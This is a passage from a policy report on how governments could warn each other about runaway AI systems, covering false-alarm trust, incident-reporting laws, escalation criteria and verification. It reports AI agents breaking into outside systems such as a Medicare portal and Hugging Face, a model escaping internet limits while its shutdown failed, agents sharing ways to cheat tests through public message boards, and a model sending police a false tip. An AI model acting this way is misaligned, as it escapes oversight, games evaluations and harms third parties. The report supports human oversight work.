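After three false alarms, the chance that a fourth warning is true falls to about 22%. Whether this matters depends on what the receiver would do in response. In the earlier examples, it was worth searching suspect servers at a probability of 2% and disconnecting a data centre at 33%. The receiver would therefore no longer be justified in disconnecting a data centre on the sender's word alone, but a search is still easily justified. It would be justified even if the receiver were certain that the sender was careless, because 5% of a careless sender's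 warnings are still true.

Explaining false alarms changes the result if careless senders find it harder to do. Suppose a careful sender can support 80% of its false alarms with records that the receiver can check, such as logs showing that a backup script had moved a file as large as the model. A careless sender can do so for only 30%. The probability that a warning is false but well explained is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% for a careful sender and 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% for a careless one. Three such warnings increase trust from 80% to 92%, because each explanation raises trust more than the error lowers it.

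If both kinds of sender could produce equally convincing explanations, trust would fall to 37% as before, so an apology that nobody can check does little to preserve trust. Once the receiver expects explanations, a single false alarm without one cuts trust to 38%, about as far as three false alarms did when nobody gave explanations.

Alternatively, the sender could state how likely it thinks the danger is. Suppose it labels each of the three warnings "10% likely". A careful sender's figure is accurate, while the true chance is only a fifth of the figure a careless sender gives. Most warnings labelled 10% should prove false, so three false ones lower the receiver's confidence that the sender is careful only from 80% to 76%. If the sender then labels a fourth warning "60% likely", the receiver should put the chance of danger at about 48%, which is high enough to justify disconnecting the data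 centre.

| | Trust in the sender | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 80% | 41% |
| After three unexplained false alarms | 37% | 22% |
| After three false alarms with checkable explanations | 92% | 46% |
| After three false alarms labelled "10% likely" | 76% | 8% if labelled "10% likely", 48% if labelled "60% likely" |

A careless sender is also harder to detect when it gives low probabilities. In this example, it could send 17 false alarms labelled "10% likely" before the receiver thought it more likely careless than careful. Two governments that exchange a few warnings a year might take a decade to find out whether each other's probabilities are reliable.

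### Does stating the probability work?

In the road-salting experiment, stating the chance of a freeze worked better than raising the threshold. When LeClerc added that probability to advice based on the 20% threshold, the compliance score rose from 1.11 to 1.20 and the expected cost of the students' decisions fell from $1,050 to $991 a night. Raising the threshold to 30% without stating the probability had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions.

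Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a stronger effect in a more abstract game. In each of 100 rounds, players could pay to avoid the risk of losing 100 tokens. When protection cost 75 tokens, most players took the risk unless persuaded to pay. Players paid 62% of the time when they received only a recommendation to do so, and 88% of the time when they saw the probability instead. As players saw more forecasts turn out wrong, they became less willing to depart from their usual choice, and this effect was more than 50% larger among those who had seen only recommendations.

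Recommendations were better at keeping players to their usual choice when that choice was correct. Giving both the probability and a recommendation provided most of the benefit of each. In a second study, Bolton and Katok also told some players how the recommendations were calculated, and found little evidence that this explanation could replace the probability.

That result concerns a general description of the method, given in advance. There is less evidence for explaining why a particular alarm was false. LeClerc cites one study that linked recognising the cause of a false alarm with greater tolerance of false alarms. PrepareCenter advises warning services to gain credibility by explaining why false alarms and near misses occur. *Cry Wolf* has a chapter on attempts to restore credibility in this way, so the idea is at least forty years old.

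Stating a probability can also backfire when it is low. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who saw that the chance of a freeze was around 20% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was the right decision. Early notices about AI have the same problem, because an official who reads a low probability may well put aside a message that deserves action. In the worked example with 10,000 flagged events, an alarm from the log monitor had only a 0.9% chance of being real, but it was still worth asking the other government to preserve its logs.

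LeClerc also designed an experiment on telling people how much the odds had risen above normal. By that measure, the 0.9% alarm is about 90 times as likely to be real as an unchecked event. Citing medical research, he warns that large ratios can frighten people into doing too much. Stating the probability and asking for one specific, easy action would probably avoid both problems, although nobody seems to have tested such a notice on officials at probabilities this low.

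### Officials are not nurses

The cry-wolf effect should be weaker for an official on a warning line than for the people in these studies. She receives few messages, and responding to them is her job. She can also ask for evidence, and checking greatly reduced the effect in the chemical plant experiment. In a nuclear case that comes close to a test, American bomber crews started their engines for the false warning of 6 June 1980 just as they had for the one three days earlier. Strategic Air Command became more cautious only later, when it changed its rules.

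When a danger is rare, a sender has few chances to recover its reputation after false alarms. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* describes a model of flood warnings in which public trust depends on recent successes and failures, and the cry-wolf effect matters more in places that seldom flood. Governments may never receive a true warning about a runaway AI system, or may receive their first one after dozens of false alarms.

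The receiver also has to consider whether a rival is telling the truth. *Cry Wolf* distinguishes naive dangers, such as storms, from cynical ones, where an opponent can take advantage of earlier false alarms. In the spring of 1973, Egypt appeared to be preparing to attack Israel. The Israeli army raised its readiness at considerable expense, although military intelligence thought war unlikely, and no attack came. In October the Egyptian army massed again. Intelligence chiefs again thought war unlikely, and did not change their minds until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. The spring alarm had seemed to prove the sceptics right, which may have done more damage than general weariness with warnings. It was one of several causes of the misjudgment, as Israeli intelligence was also convinced that Egypt would not fight without better aircraft.

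*Warning about War*, a book on how foreign-policy officials respond to warnings of conflict, identifies several influences on whether officials listen: the credibility of the person warning them, how hard the case is to interpret, what else is on their agenda and whether the warning contradicts existing policy. A government that has just announced a successful summit might therefore dismiss an accurate first warning from its new partner, even though that partner has never raised a false alarm.

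### When the sender goes quiet

Fear of the cry-wolf effect can lead forecasters and agencies to miss real threats. American tornado forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They now raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Some observers suspect that the criticism of WHO after 2009 had a similar effect on its response to Ebola.

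Simmons defends the forecasters' change, with some support from his own research. He and Sutter found that false alarms and shorter notice affected casualties about equally, so trading one for the other could leave casualties roughly unchanged. But a false tornado warning interrupts thousands of people, while a false alert from one duty officer to another takes up a few hours' work and does much less harm. The advance notice lost by avoiding such false alerts could have given the receiver days to find an escaped copy.

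In the Bayesian example, the sender's warning alone was no longer enough to get a data centre disconnected after three false alarms, but it still justified a search. A government that keeps quiet to protect its credibility also gives up the chance of that search. Concern about false alarms is therefore a reasonable argument for waiting before demanding drastic action, but a poor one for withholding an early notice.

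Officials may still stay quiet more often than they should, because others see their false alarms but not their failures to warn. A false alarm can be traced to a date and a sender. When a tornado strikes without warning, the damage is visible and forecasters count it as a miss. But if a government decides not to mention a suspicious transfer and nothing comes of it, nobody abroad will know that there was a decision to make.

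## Which AI events should trigger a warning abroad?

A written trigger names the events that officials must report, so it would leave less to the discretion of those who would rather stay quiet. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States contain triggers, but these require companies to report to authorities in the EU or in their own state, usually after an incident has hurt someone. None of the laws requires those authorities to warn a foreign government, and none would have required a warning abroad about the best-known incidents of 2026. A trigger would prompt a warning sooner if it named facts that a company can confirm from its own records within hours, such as a missing copy of a model or an agent's unauthorized entry into a foreign computer system.

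### Existing triggers and deadlines

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, as a failure of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Since August 2025, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't.

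The deadlines are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must report even if they only have good reason to suspect that their model was the cause. The five-day category comes closest to covering a runaway AI system, because it includes a model that copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the company's systems.

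A separate duty applies to makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes harm such as a death or an injury
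- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes a death or an injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The deception trigger doesn't apply to tests designed to provoke deception. A developer has 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.

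New York's legislature passed a broader rule in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act would have covered the escape of a model's weights or a critical failure of controls, even if nobody had been hurt, provided there was evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act largely adopts California's definition but gives companies only 72 hours to report.

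| Rule | In force | Trigger closest to a runaway system | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2025 | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies out its own weights | 5 days after the company learns its model was involved | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
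| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | From 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident happened | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

All these deadlines run from the moment the company knows something, so none of them limits how long it can take to notice.

An office that receives a report could pass it on to another country. The AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information where necessary, but only with non-EU regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. California may forward its reports to the federal government, and federal officials would then have to decide whether to tell anyone else.

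Suppose a company in San Francisco discovers that a copy of its model has moved to a server in Singapore. SB 53 requires the company to report this only if somebody is hurt or the model deceived the company to escape. If the company has signed the Code and sells the model in Europe, it should tell the AI Office within five days, but nobody has to tell Singapore's government.

### Eight questions for an international warning

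Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a set of triggers specifically for warnings between countries. An assessor works through eight questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing law exclude this kind of incident, as many do with military AI?
3. Did an AI system help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control?
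4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and does the harm reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a failure other systems or countries might share?

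The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. Any of the events in the third question leads straight to "escalate", even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations works the same way for a single case of smallpox. Severe cross-border harm also leads to "escalate", while a near miss as described in the eighth question leads to "alert".

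The team then applied the questions to ten incidents. Five came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard":

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian military intelligence influence campaign; a Russian-linked network of websites that planted disinformation in AI training data |
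| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI was unconfirmed; military AI that selects targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to tell the police about a violent user who later carried out a school shooting |

Only the coding agent case tested loss of control. Under the third question, every loss of control should lead to "escalate", but this case produced an alert. Investigators had not identified the agent's operator, so perhaps nobody could tell whether the operator had lost control of it or was willing to let it continue. Whatever the reason, the phrase "loss of control" wasn't enough to determine the response. Two governments that used the phrase in an agreement could easily disagree about whether it applied to a particular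 case.

Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions of their own and defer to existing law, which often leaves out military AI. If the United States and China used these questions, they would need to include military AI, because a malfunctioning military system can look like an attack.

### How much the test can show

The same team wrote the questions and judged the answers, and it acknowledges that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The deepfake and psychological harm cases depended heavily on judgement. Both reached "escalate" because the assessors combined many small harms into one severe one, but neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm when the assessors used the scale's numerical descriptions.

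The test also can't show how many false alarms the questions would cause, because it used ten well-known AI incidents chosen to cover different kinds of risk. Edelstein and colleagues gave Annex 2 a much stronger test, which included many events that didn't matter abroad. The ten incidents do help show where the questions are hard to answer, which was the team's main purpose.

The work has also appeared as a longer preprint, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, and a plain summary, Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*. The summary lists three faults in existing laws, while the workshop paper lists four.

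### Waiting for someone to be hurt

Existing laws are mostly triggered only by confirmed harm, which is their most serious fault for runaway systems. A developer may detect its model's weights leaving its network, but any harm will happen on someone else's computers, where the developer can't see it. The people harmed may not know that an AI system was involved. Gomez and colleagues argue for an earlier trigger when severe and irreversible harm is likely, the time to intervene is short, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. An escaped copy of a dangerous model meets all three conditions. Of the triggers they examined in the AI Act and California's SB 53, only the SB 53 clause on deception applies without confirmed harm.

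This criticism is slightly unfair to the EU's rules as a whole, because the Code's five-day reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches covers a model that copies itself to an outside system. But the Code is voluntary, and the cybersecurity breach category comes from the Code, not from the Act's definition of a serious incident.

The laws also assess incidents one at a time. In the deepfake case, users made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, but no single image would have counted as a severe incident. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to count computer failures with the same root cause together. A similar rule would help with runaway systems, because the same weakness can produce several minor escapes before a serious one. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) describes how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all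 reached outside systems through one badly configured test environment, run by the Israeli start-up Irregular. Each company, looking only at its own models, might have treated this as an isolated mistake.

Some legal thresholds are also impractical to test in an emergency. To decide whether a model has infringed fundamental rights, a company would have to identify every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each would look like in its data. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are much clearer, but they exclude all smaller incidents. Gomez and colleagues prefer the financial rules, which set moderate thresholds on several measures, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or effects in at least two EU countries.

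The remaining fault concerns harms with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would always be on, so the paper suggests reporting abnormal increases instead. This problem matters less for a runaway system, which usually has a moment of escape, even if nobody notices it at the time.

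### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during the company's internal training and evaluation. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent found a way to run its own instructions on the server. It also read parts of some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI told the Australians that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or deleted anything.

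Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email.

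News of the break-in took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the Australian authorities took nine more to pass the news on. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said Altman didn't mention the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

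Bot Mutiny also relays OpenAI's explanation that it took the 29 days to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its reason for waiting was understandable, but it could have told the agencies early on only that an agent had entered the portal and that details would follow. Services Australia could then have closed the weakness four weeks earlier.

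None of the rules would have required such a notice. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so SB 53 probably didn't apply. If the portal had been in the EU, the Code might have given OpenAI until 17 August to tell the AI Office, but only if the company considered the breach serious. Under the eight questions, the incident would have been at least an alert, because it revealed a failure that could affect other countries.

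The incident did affect other systems. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the wider list in late September, and OpenAI later told the government about a sixth site. Anthropic then searched its own records and told a parliamentary inquiry that it had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). That answer was also useful to Australia, and a rule could require every developer to search its records and report the result after a confirmed incident at any of them.

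### A failed shutdown and some real websites

The 2026 incident closest to a runaway system, as the term is used here, may be one that did no known damage. In September, an OpenAI research model got around the company's internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that the model used a loophole in DNS, the system that matches website names to numerical addresses. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

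OpenAI said in its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. News of the incident came out within a week of the pause. A month later, the company stopped giving such models internet access during training, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

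It is unclear whether SB 53 covered this. Using a loophole is not necessarily deception, and someone would also have to judge whether the model's behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The eight questions lead to "escalate" if two and a half hours without a working shutdown counts as loss of control, and probably to "alert" if it doesn't. Escalating would have been excessive, because no foreign government had a server to search. But other developers might have had a shutdown system with the same fault, which is a good reason for an alert.

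In a milder case, Anthropic reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police complained that they had waited two months to hear about the incident.

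As far as Anthropic's report shows, no foreign government needed to protect its systems from these actions. If the same model had sent a false tip to the police in Toronto, a trigger based on unauthorised contact with a foreign government's system would have led to a warning, but one based on harm still would not.

| Incident | When outsiders learned | California's SB 53 | EU Code, if it applied | The eight questions |
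|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | Services Australia after 83 days | Probably no report | Perhaps a report within 5 days | Alert |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | Press within a week of the pause | Arguable | Probably no report | Escalate or alert |
| Anthropic models act on real websites | Philadelphia police after two months | Probably no report | Probably no report | Alert, if the failure could affect others |

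Even a "yes" in the columns for California or the EU would have meant a report to an office in Sacramento or Brussels.

### Would broad triggers flood the channel?

Warnings should arguably cover near misses, because serious incidents often follow smaller ones. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. OpenAI conceded in its report on the incident that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", as Fortune (2026) reported in August. The agents had used a file-sharing service as a message board to swap ways of cheating on a test. In September, Fortune (2026) described another incident in which OpenAI's agents turned a German wiki into a message board for the same purpose. A government that had heard about one of these message boards could have asked operators to look for the other.

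Outside authorities also know least about near misses. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only people who can see a hazard before it does harm, and they have the least incentive to report it. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, partly to overcome this reluctance to report. No binding AI rule requires companies to report near misses.

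However, a broad enough trigger would flood the channel. If each of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts that OpenAI's internal monitoring raised in five months had called for a warning, that one company would have generated about seven warnings a day, and a duty officer in Beijing or Canberra could have done little with them.

Far fewer events seem to qualify if the trigger requires an actual failure outside a deliberate test. In September OpenAI launched *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for publishing cases in which its models behave in ways it didn't intend. The first batch contained six reports from the previous six months (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which leaves out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, includes 24 incidents from companies' public documents and two that companies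 shared anonymously.

If five leading developers each had one reportable near miss a month, the channel would carry about 60 notices a year, which two duty officers could easily handle. The figure is probably too low because it includes only incidents that companies noticed and chose to publish. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed. The number of agents is growing, so a trigger that produces 60 notices in one year might produce several hundred a few years later.

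On balance, the volume of reports is a good reason not to send raw alerts abroad, but it is a weak reason to withhold near misses. Governments could limit the volume further by asking for immediate notice only when an agent has accessed something outside its developer's network or kept running after an attempt to stop it. The rest could go in a monthly list, which governments could shorten if it grew too long without losing the urgent notices.

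Publicity can't replace such notices. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news reports about AI incidents. Its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classed the July break-in as an incident on the day OpenAI claimed responsibility. The entries are machine-written and don't represent the OECD's official views. More importantly, a monitor that relies on the press can't warn anyone about an incident before the press reports it.

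### Triggers that a company can check within hours

OpenAI said in September that it was "past time" to define when companies should share such incidents, and that it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. The wording they agree on will largely determine how soon a warning can go out. The table compares wordings from existing rules with some simpler ones. The times are rough estimates of how long a company would need to establish the facts after first noticing something odd.

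| Trigger wording | What the company must establish | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| The model infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights | Which obligations apply, and a legal view on each | Months |
| The incident did more than $1 billion of damage | The total damage, and the model's part in it | Weeks or months after the harm |
| The model's deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe | What the model did, and an expert judgement of the risk | Days or weeks |
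| The developer lost control of the model | What the model did, and what counts as control | Hours to weeks |
| An agent entered an outside system without permission | The agent's actions and the limits of its task | Hours |
| A copy of the weights has left, or the company can't account for it | Storage and transfer records | Hours, if the company keeps good records |
| An agent was still running an hour after the first attempt to stop it | Two times in a log | Minutes |
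| The company suspended training or cut internet access because of something a model did | Its own decision | Minutes |

Wordings that require a judgement about harm, risk or law take longer to check than those that, like the 1988 agreement on missile launches, describe an event. A company can quickly establish for itself whether such an event has happened, but another government would still want evidence that the company was right.

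Like the EU's rule for radiation warnings, the suspension trigger depends on the sender's own protective measures. It would have covered both OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access. But it would give companies a reason not to pause, so it should only supplement the other triggers.

The one-hour trigger would also have applied to OpenAI's research model, which ran for two and a half hours after the alarm, but not to the Medicare agent, which had finished its work weeks before anyone looked. The trigger for entering an outside system would have covered the Medicare agent. With a 24-hour deadline, the notice would have reached Australia on about 13 August, four weeks before the email did.

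The Medicare agent would still have gone unnoticed for nearly eight weeks, however the rule was worded, because a company can't report what it hasn't seen. OpenAI found the intrusion only when it searched its old records after the Hugging Face incident. Governments could require such searches whenever a developer confirms that an agent has broken into an outside system. Every developer of similar agents would then have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to check its logs for the same behaviour and report the result, even if it found nothing.

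## How could another government check a warning about an AI system?

A government that receives a warning can usually find out for itself whether someone broke into its systems and whether those systems are still vulnerable. It is much harder to check whether an AI system was responsible, whether a person was directing it and whether it is still running, because the developer holds most of that evidence. No two governments are publicly known to have agreed on how to share it. In December 2026 Britain confirmed an American warning about flaws in encryption while the details stayed secret, but a mathematical result is far easier to check than a model's behaviour.

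### Five claims in one message

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American company's agent has escaped, has broken into a shipping firm in Shanghai and is still active, and that nobody ordered it to do this. Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Beijing needs to believe only that there was a break-in to search the firm's network, but it needs to believe that nobody ordered the break-in before it rules out an American attack.

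| Claim | Useful evidence | Who holds it | Can the receiver check it without the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happened | Signs of a break-in, altered files, unusual traffic | The victim, its network operator and its cloud company | Yes |
| An AI system did it | The speed and pattern of the actions, and matching records of a model's session | The victim has the first, the developer the second | Partly |
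| No person was directing it | The agent's instructions, the full record of its run, intercepted messages | The developer or the customer running the agent, and perhaps intelligence agencies | Rarely |
| It is still going on | Running programs, network traffic, bills for computing time | Cloud companies and network operators, and the developer for its own machines | Only in the places it can search |
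| The receiver is exposed | Its own software, passwords and network records | Its own operators | Yes, once it knows what to look for |

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the evidence was divided between Hugging Face and OpenAI. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July. Hugging Face's staff had seen many thousands of actions spread across short-lived environments and concluded that autonomous agents were responsible. They reported the attack to the police but didn't know which model the agents used. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day that OpenAI's models were probably involved.

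The victim therefore established the first claim and much of the second without help. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why victims tend to get no further than that. A victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them. The company that hosts the model has detailed logs for every account, but doesn't know which of its many sessions to look at. In this case, nobody could name OpenAI until the two investigations were connected.

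If a victim's records and a developer's logs agree on times, files and passwords, that is strong evidence, because each side collected its records separately. The victim can make the test stricter by withholding a few details and asking the developer to supply them.

The third claim is harder to check, partly because the answer may not be yes or no. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those a user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started by itself, and those whose origin nobody can determine. OpenAI's staff had told the agents to solve a hacking test and had switched off some safeguards, but the agents chose to attack Hugging Face. A foreign government could accept this whole account and still dispute whether a person was responsible.

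The fourth claim is easier to prove than to disprove. A cloud company can confirm that a copy is running on its servers, but finding none there doesn't rule out copies on other companies' servers. A victim may also wrongly assume that the system has been contained when an attack stops. The break-in at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not take its first containment measures until a week later.

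Victims can't tell who else is exposed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also attacked another online service, and OpenAI was much better placed than Hugging Face to discover that.

### Several confirmations from one set of logs

A receiving government might hear the same account from the developer, the developer's own government, a national AI institute and a private security firm. If all of them worked from the developer's logs, it has only one source. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings and worked with METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, on a separate assessment of the models' behaviour. Outside experts can catch mistakes and omissions in a company's account, but they may not notice if a relevant log is missing.

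Better record-keeping only partly solves this. Some logs are designed to reveal any later changes, but *HANSARD* (2026), which proposes a system for investigating AI agents, notes that such a log can prove its entries are unaltered but not that they are complete. It also warns against treating a model's explanation of its actions as evidence of what caused them, as Anthropic's monitor did with Claude Mythos 5.

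National AI institutes could be more independent if they had their own access to AI systems. Outside evaluators complain that developers give them inconsistent access and only days to work, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

Evidence from outside the developer is scattered among cloud companies and the organisations that use an AI system. These organisations often have their own logs, and the EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep them. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that these users must report a serious incident to the system's provider before they tell the authorities, and it recommends telling both at once. The authorities would then have a chance to secure evidence before the provider had settled on an explanation.

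Intelligence agencies may be the only independent source on whether a person gave the AI system its orders. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* notes that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors, rather than the AI systems' own records, revealed the Russian influence operations among its test cases.

### Accident or attack?

Investigators normally trace a cyberattack by comparing its code and servers with those of earlier attacks, and by looking for clues in language and politics. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a review of AI in cybersecurity, says that one well-supported report takes weeks. Attackers also plant false clues and reuse other groups' tools. An AI agent can mislead investigators without trying to, because if it uses public hacking tools and leaked passwords, it will leave traces like those of any human group that uses them.

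Even a correct trace may not reveal who is to blame. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates the questions of which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Answering one doesn't settle the others. The paper cites the Tallinn Manual, an expert guide to international law on cyber operations, which says that an operation's origin in government networks is "usually insufficient evidence" that the state was behind it. In the Shanghai example, Beijing might quickly trace the intrusion to an American company. If it then assumed that Washington had ordered it, it would mistake an accident for an attack.

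The opposite mistake, taking a deliberate attack for a runaway AI, is also plausible. Chocron and colleagues cite the espionage campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets. The campaign may have looked to some of those targets much like the Hugging Face break-in, with an agent working through their systems at machine speed. The agents' instructions best distinguished the two cases, but the victims could not see them, as Anthropic and OpenAI could. A government caught running such a campaign could claim that a model had escaped.

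The incident behind a warning may have been staged. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises the possibility that a party to a treaty restricting AI development could cause incidents to justify keeping the restrictions. It also cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 (57%) to malicious actors. The count includes more than break-ins, so it is a poor guide to any one case, but it gives a government that receives a warning no reason to presume an accident.

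Two kinds of evidence could help a government judge a warning before it finishes a full investigation. The first is the agents' target. Breaking into a company to find the answers to a test would be strange behavior for spies, just as the five missiles reported in the 1983 Soviet false alarm would have been a strange first strike. The second is the access the sender gives up. If Washington tells Beijing which passwords the agent stole and which servers it is using, Beijing can shut it out. An attacker would normally want to keep that access, so sharing these details is some evidence of good faith, although a clever attacker might sacrifice one route and keep another.

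### The cost of showing proof

The most convincing evidence about a runaway AI system is often the most damaging to share. A complete record of the system's run could show a rival what an unreleased model can do and how its developer tests it. The record would also describe the security gaps the system used, so anyone who obtained it before the gaps were closed could repeat the break-in.

Sharing intelligence poses a similar problem. If American spies know that a copy is running in a Chinese data centre because they are watching it, they would lose their access by proving it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) suggests that states could submit such evidence under seal, as parties do in some international criminal trials. But it also calls for a rule against claims that rest on classified evidence the accused state can't test. These proposals are hard to combine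 because the accused state is often the one the sender most wants to hide its sources from.

That rule makes sense for an accusation, which may lead to sanctions or retaliation. It would be too strict for a warning in which the sender asks the receiver to search its own servers, because the receiver can test the claim by searching. The sender could therefore give a location without saying how it found out, although the receiver might infer from the location alone that someone is watching.

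### The encryption warning of December 2026

In the first week of December, governments confirmed a warning without publishing the proof. On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. On 3 December, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms but told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

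On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact dates, according to Anthropic (2026). The public doesn't know whether both companies found the same weakness or how the NCSC decided the discovery was valid. The NCSC may have checked the mathematics itself or trusted the Americans' check.

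Another government could check a warning that rests on a mathematical argument. A competent mathematician in any country can go through the argument line by line without knowing who found it. The government sending the warning may not have to reveal the method. If a weakness lets someone read encrypted messages, the receiving government can encrypt a random message and ask the sender to read it back. If the full attack would take too long, the sender can demonstrate it on a weakened version of the encryption.

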